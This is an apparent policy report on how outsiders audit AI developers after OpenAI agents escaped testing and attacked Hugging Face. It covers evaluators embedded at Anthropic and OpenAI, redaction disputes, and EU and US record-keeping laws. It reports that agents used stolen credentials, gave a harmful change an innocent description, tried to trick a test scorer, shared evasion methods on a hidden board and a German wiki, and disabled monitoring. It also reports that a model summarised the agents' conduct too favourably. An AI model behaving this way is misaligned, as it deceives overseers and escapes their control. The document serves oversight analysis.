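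The model often described the agents' behaviour too favourably. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change an innocent description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious. The investigators did not see the model lie to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

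An OpenAI model sorted the evidence about OpenAI models, a direct conflict of interest that a company in another industry would be unlikely to allow. Wijk and colleagues list this as a limitation and think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that an inquiry on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without AI. A model from another developer would have removed the conflict, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor. An easier safeguard would be to have people read a random sample of the passages the model marked as harmless and report how often it was wrong.

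The counts that depend on the model's judgment, such as the 700 agents in the attack, are therefore less certain than the message trace. A person can check whether a message matches the action that wrote it much more easily than they can check a thousand pages of interpretation.

### Was it independent?

Critics mainly object to who controlled the arrangement. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who point out that government investigators with legal powers examine plane crashes and chemical explosions. As far as they knew, the only people to examine this incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They added that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejects the argument that AI companies have too many secrets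 to give outsiders access. She says outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

The foreign inspectors at Creusot Forge are an example. But they came with a regulator that could delay a reactor's restart, whereas METR had no way to enforce its requests.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that agents used the secret board throughout May and June. It also reports that staff discovered one escape to the internet and cleaned up the system, but the agents broke out again two days later. The agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out most of the activity in May and June and the part of the attack on OpenAI's own systems that came after 13 July. The investigators could describe how the agents behaved during that period, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them earlier. The NTSB's main finding about Boeing concerned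 training, guidance and oversight, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded questions of that sort.

The investigators write that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these considerations affected their "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. METR took no fee, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by the plants they audited. But it depends on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next.

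Wijk and colleagues reply that they stand by their conclusions despite these tradeoffs. They praise OpenAI for bringing them in during its own investigation, answering their questions and handing over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they call this an "excellent precedent". The report gives some support to this view, because it discloses that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the attack, a fact the company had no obvious reason to publicise. The investigators also read the agents' reasoning and found that most were looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, in the hope of tricking it. This corrects the usual explanation, which OpenAI had given according to The Decoder, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

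The critics have the stronger argument on scope, because OpenAI chose the dates and the agreement excluded the most awkward questions about the company. On the remaining questions, the investigators tested the records they received and published the results when the records fell short. Because the next company is free to offer less, the value of this precedent depends on what that company agrees to.

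### OpenAI's own report, and a website in Germany

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The two should not count as independent confirmation of each other, because both relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI also drew on the outside investigation. Where both state the same fact, they may have taken it from the same transcript. The investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

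Other outsiders found a record that OpenAI had not supplied. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the public internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission. The Next Web reports that they were part of a group that found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The group traced the edits to OpenAI agents that had used the site to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions.

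This activity dated from May, so it fell outside the period METR and Redwood could examine. OpenAI's officials had known about it for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Von Arx and Byrd had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's files. They could find the messages because the agents had left them on someone else's website, so OpenAI's choice of dates and transcripts did not limit what they could see.

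## October to December 2026: evaluators placed inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after METR and Redwood published their report on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access to its non-public systems and records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would follow and give evaluators "employee-like access".

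In August the investigators at OpenAI had worked from transcripts that the company copied for them, and the first selection missed most of the attack. An employee can search the company's systems, find a file that nobody mentioned, and ask a colleague about it. Evaluators with the same freedom could check whether the company had shown them everything relevant.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

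### The dispute over publication

In the same article, published on 13 October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

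Another unnamed source said that a trade secret may also be evidence of risk, a problem that supervision cannot solve. For example, a company may want to hide how it trained a model so quickly, but an evaluator needs that information to judge how soon more dangerous models will arrive.

OpenAI had already given outside evaluators access under strict terms that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers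 could not independently disclose what it had cut.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards. They had not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's statement that it made the fixes, and no outside check that they work.

On 14 October METR proposed better terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had by then become more willing to compromise.

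### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks.

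The six evaluators still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

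METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

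Anthropic had announced another partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards with access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, though the details were still being worked out. In October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

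Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces.

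Krell is right that six people cannot read everything. They could read a random sample of transcripts, but it might miss rare incidents. Even if 1,000 sampled transcripts showed nothing wrong, up to about 3,000 in every million could still contain a problem.

### A report with most of its evidence removed

On 5 November METR published a different study, on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, for which it had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The study still gives an idea of what the public may learn when an evaluator sees a great deal and the company can redact the report.

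METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Access to internal records changed the estimate of acceleration. Anthropic tracks its models with an index of benchmark scores, and the technical document for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), but nobody could have found it from the released models alone. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal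 data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

While inside Anthropic, METR saw the results of informal polls in which employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

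Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report METR was least sure about.

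McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but it applies to almost any detailed evidence about fast progress. One remedy is to let a second evaluator read the full version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar process, in which Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a company risk report. With both versions, a reviewer can judge whether the cuts mislead the public.

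### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, before it had announced its own evaluators. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI and the former employees disagree about the reasons for the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

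The three say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

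OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, each more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that it gave to NPR, the company said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

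The three also warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking. An evaluator who relies on interviews has to consider whether staff feel free to answer, whatever the reasons for the dismissals. A company can reduce this uncertainty by telling employees in writing what they may share with an evaluator.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The company linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement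 with four firms*).

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Their task is to find out whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company's intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
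- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, using a sample of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitors again.

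Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of whether finished models behave as intended and look for gaps. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

### What the evaluators can check

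The Anthropic–METR and OpenAI–Apollo agreements both place six people inside a company, but they differ in how freely those people can find and report problems.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Internal systems, on terms close to those of the company's risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
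| Grounds for withholding access | Customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | Technical infeasibility, security risks, protection of intellectual property |
| Staff | May share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves whom Apollo may interview |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
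| Disclosing a redaction | METR can say whether it was justified | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

An evaluator who can search a company's systems can sample the original records, while one who receives "selected" or "relevant" material first has to find out who selected it and what they left out. Apollo's claim about internal use depends heavily on which kind of access it gets. The behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitors doesn't show how much they missed, so Apollo would also need a random sample of runs that no monitor flagged. It will have access to the monitoring systems, which may let it draw that sample.

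METR's work at OpenAI has a similar limit, since its freedom applies to one training run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones reports. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure close to what an employee studying the same questions would have. Mother Jones also found that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

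The interview rules differ just as much. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts an Apollo researcher, Apollo has to tell the company before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). An employee with a complaint about a manager may not want the company to know about the meeting. Transluce can speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the agents' messages on the German wiki, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could lead an evaluator to a failure that no official report mentions.

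Apollo has the right to explain redactions, which is an improvement on the summer exercise, when METR and Redwood could not disclose them. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to see which conclusions had their supporting evidence redacted.

### When the company has to vouch for its staff

Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to do so, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

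Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for two days in September. Apollo could check the monitor's logs, find no entries for those days, and publish the finding. The engineer's remark would be a tip, and the finding would rest on an original record.

If Apollo cannot reach the logs, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. A signed statement is more reliable than an informal remark, because somebody at the company should have checked it and can be held to it. But it adds no independent evidence. In August the investigators had to rely on an attestation for the period whose messages OpenAI had erased, and a senior partner at Deloitte Brazil knowingly signed a false one.

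If OpenAI refuses, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said. Readers would learn that the company had declined to confirm something, but not whether the monitor had failed, the details were a trade secret, or the engineer was wrong.

There is a reasonable case for requiring more than an employee's word, since people misremember and repeat rumours. Financial auditors also need more than answers from staff, but when they doubt an answer, they look for a record. Under this rule, the company's signed attestation can replace the record. The rule may also skew what gets published, since OpenAI has less reason to attest to an embarrassing fact than to a flattering one. Readers could judge this more easily if Apollo stated which findings rest on records, which rest on attestations, and how many attestations OpenAI refused.

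### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it can probably afford to walk away from a bad agreement. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

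Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait for another arrangement but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Auditors in the Gujarat trial were paid from a pool, but they were also assigned at random, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

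On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out conditions for an evaluator's independence. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its payment should not depend on its findings. A fixed fee would meet the payment condition. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so any large deal to deploy Anthropic's models could conflict with the condition on other business.

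Neither ITPro nor Mother Jones reports who pays for the four assessments at OpenAI. Goodfire's position is unusual because OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as evidence of Goodfire's motives, but OpenAI remains a possible buyer.

### Are the limits justified?

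OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for judging its safety claims.

An AI company could also reasonably ask whether every evaluator can protect the company's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

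Critics said the November terms do not match what Altman promised. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access and are not there to do one specific job. Von Arx asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack access and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but he also thought they fell short of the pledge.

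The lack of a standard explains why access terms vary, but it is a weak reason for narrow terms, because Anthropic had granted much wider access a month earlier. Security might justify escorts or company-owned laptops. It is a less convincing reason for OpenAI to know which employees had approached an evaluator, unless the company fears that staff will reveal secrets the evaluator is not supposed to have.

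None of these agreements appears to have produced a published report by early December. METR's review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October, only five days after the company announced the embedded team. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detection. Its four months will end in March 2027 if they began with the November announcement.

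## Legal powers over AI developers' records as of December 2026

Outside evaluators work at OpenAI and Anthropic under contracts, and either company can offer less access next time unless a law prevents it. The European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws that require developers to make certain records, although some of the strongest duties have not yet taken effect.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

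| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records must exist? | Technical documentation with test logs, quality-system documents, automatic operating logs | Technical documentation with evaluation results, and incident records for the most powerful models | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports |
| For how long? | 10 years for documents, at least 6 months for operating logs | 10 years for the technical documentation held by a foreign developer's EU representative | 5 years for anything cut from a published document |
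| Who may see them? | National authorities and, for some systems, a certification body | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The public, and a state office that receives summaries and incident reports |
| Can an outsider demand originals? | Yes, and source code as a last resort | Any information needed to judge compliance, and access to the model | Only through a subpoena or a lawsuit |
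| What can a false or missing record cost? | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a missing record, €7.5 million or 1 percent for misleading an authority | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |

The amounts are maximums, and for large companies the higher of the two EU figures applies.

Of the three, only the high-risk rules mention test logs. The maker of a high-risk system must keep them, along with test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The developer of a general-purpose model must describe its evaluations and give the results. In the valve example, the high-risk rule covers the pressure files, and the general-purpose rule covers something closer to the quarterly report.

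### The EU's high-risk rules

These rules resemble the older ones for medicines and reactors. The maker of a high-risk system must have written procedures for testing it before, during and after development, for handling serious incidents and for keeping records. If the system breaks the rules, the maker must correct or withdraw it. The system must automatically keep logs of its own operation. The maker may delete these logs after six months unless another law sets a different period, so an inspector who learns of a fault in the second year might find the test records but no log of what the system did.

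National authorities get "full access" to an AI system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

For some systems, the maker must also hire a notified body, a certification company approved by a national government. It examines the technical documentation and periodically audits the quality system. This requirement applies to AI in products that already need such a check, including many medical devices, and to some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, do the assessment themselves.

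None of this is enforceable yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, and the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Asking for documents, then for the model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office.

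The first step is usually a written request. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer for the documentation the act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for the answer.

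An evaluation log could count as other information, but the developer would still be the one to find, copy and send the files. The Commission's procedural rules require an electronic signature on documents that companies send. The signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether someone edited it before signing.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if the office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the office may ask for, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the source code, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder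 the evaluation.

The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators. This prevents the developer from learning which tests they ran, but the evaluators must then keep their own reliable record, since the developer's computers will not have one.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that has a current agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have to explain it, but would not be automatically disqualified.

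These powers are much wider than the access METR and Redwood had in August, when OpenAI selected and copied the transcripts. But they are designed for testing a model, and neither article lets officials enter an office and interview engineers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate power, in Article 75a, to inspect premises and question people about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including systems that a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT appears to be one of these systems, so inspectors might be able to use this power to enter OpenAI's offices.

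The Commission has five years from an offence to impose a fine. A request for information restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### Five samples from each test

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, adds more precise duties on records. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

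Under the code's safety chapter, a developer keeps detailed descriptions of its model evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing the model. It keeps records of serious incidents for at least five years. The Commission may have ten years to impose a fine, so a developer could properly delete an incident record that the Commission still needed, unless the Commission had already asked for it. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it.

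A developer must send the AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models. For every relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The developer must supply more samples if the AI Office asks for them.

Officials can learn from five samples what a test looked like, but not much about how often something went wrong. If all five are clean, up to 45 percent of the runs could still contain a problem, by the formula for clean samples used earlier. With 300 clean samples, the limit falls to about 1 percent. The developer also draws the samples itself, from a list of runs that it compiled. To check whether the list left out failed or abandoned runs, an official would need another source, such as the developer's records of how much computing each evaluation used.

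In a November open letter to EU leaders, reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several advocacy groups also wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They said the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

### The first requests, and a dispute about testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

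Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". They were binding despite this title, because under Article 91, which covers models, the developer "shall supply" the information. For AI systems, by contrast, companies may decline to answer a simple request.

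OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Euronews, cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026)). On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that newer models are harder to monitor.

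Virkkunen said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, so even the threat of a fine may not produce a complete answer.

The companies may also have a legal defence, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the act would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Punto Informatico expects the official's broad reading to lead to court cases.

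The dispute matters for evaluation logs because developers run many of their most important tests before release. If the developer later sells the model in the EU, it has to document those tests. But the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Under the lawyers' reading of the act, the Commission could not demand that model's logs, whereas under the official's reading it could, but only because the agents escaped. Under either reading, it is unclear whether the Commission could demand the logs of a dangerous test that the developer contained.

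### What the American states require

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model that summarises the assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

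Developers may cut trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the cuts and keep the removed text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can seek its penalties.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep evaluation logs or hire an auditor, and it gives no inspector a right to see original records. California could punish a developer for falsely reporting that a model had passed every test. But officials would first need a reason to doubt the report, and the law gives them no routine way to find one.

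The RAISE Act went further in the version New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing, and to keep those records for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterward. An inspector could have used these records much as Gross and Hein used the weighing sheets at IBT.

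Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that rewrote it to follow California's model. The amendments appear to have removed the duty to record tests in enough detail to repeat them. The final act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not yet enforce it in December 2026.

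Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California's 2025–26 legislative session, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help customers and regulators find out whether an auditor had a poor history, but it would not give auditors access to developers' records.

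### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

On 23 July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a broader proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors took it from a larger bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The sponsors want to avoid having different rules in each state, so the final version could weaken state laws as well as add to them.

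Under a model that the nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for, the government would license competing private organisations to verify that a developer has adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unsound. Fathom (2026) argues that competition would let methods improve faster than a fixed legal standard could. It still wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent.

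The experiment in Gujarat suggests another risk, which is that if developers choose and pay their verifiers, competition may reward the verifier that asks for the fewest records. The threat of losing a licence would counter this only if the government regularly rechecked a sample of the verifiers' work.

In September OpenAI endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

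President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. A company that broke it by refusing to show its auditor a record would risk bad publicity but no fine under the accord.

### California sues OpenAI

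Officials can also obtain an AI company's records under older laws. In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, are both much older than SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety while it tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Some allegations concern records directly. The complaint cites OpenAI's own report, in early October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because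 of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

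Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). The number came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and reported, so the true number could be higher.

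California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, but it could be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct and an order to change OpenAI's practices. Court-ordered disclosure may be at least as important, because each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators do not limit these powers.

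The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. Under section 1519, prosecutors could charge an employee who falsified an evaluation log to obstruct the inquiry.

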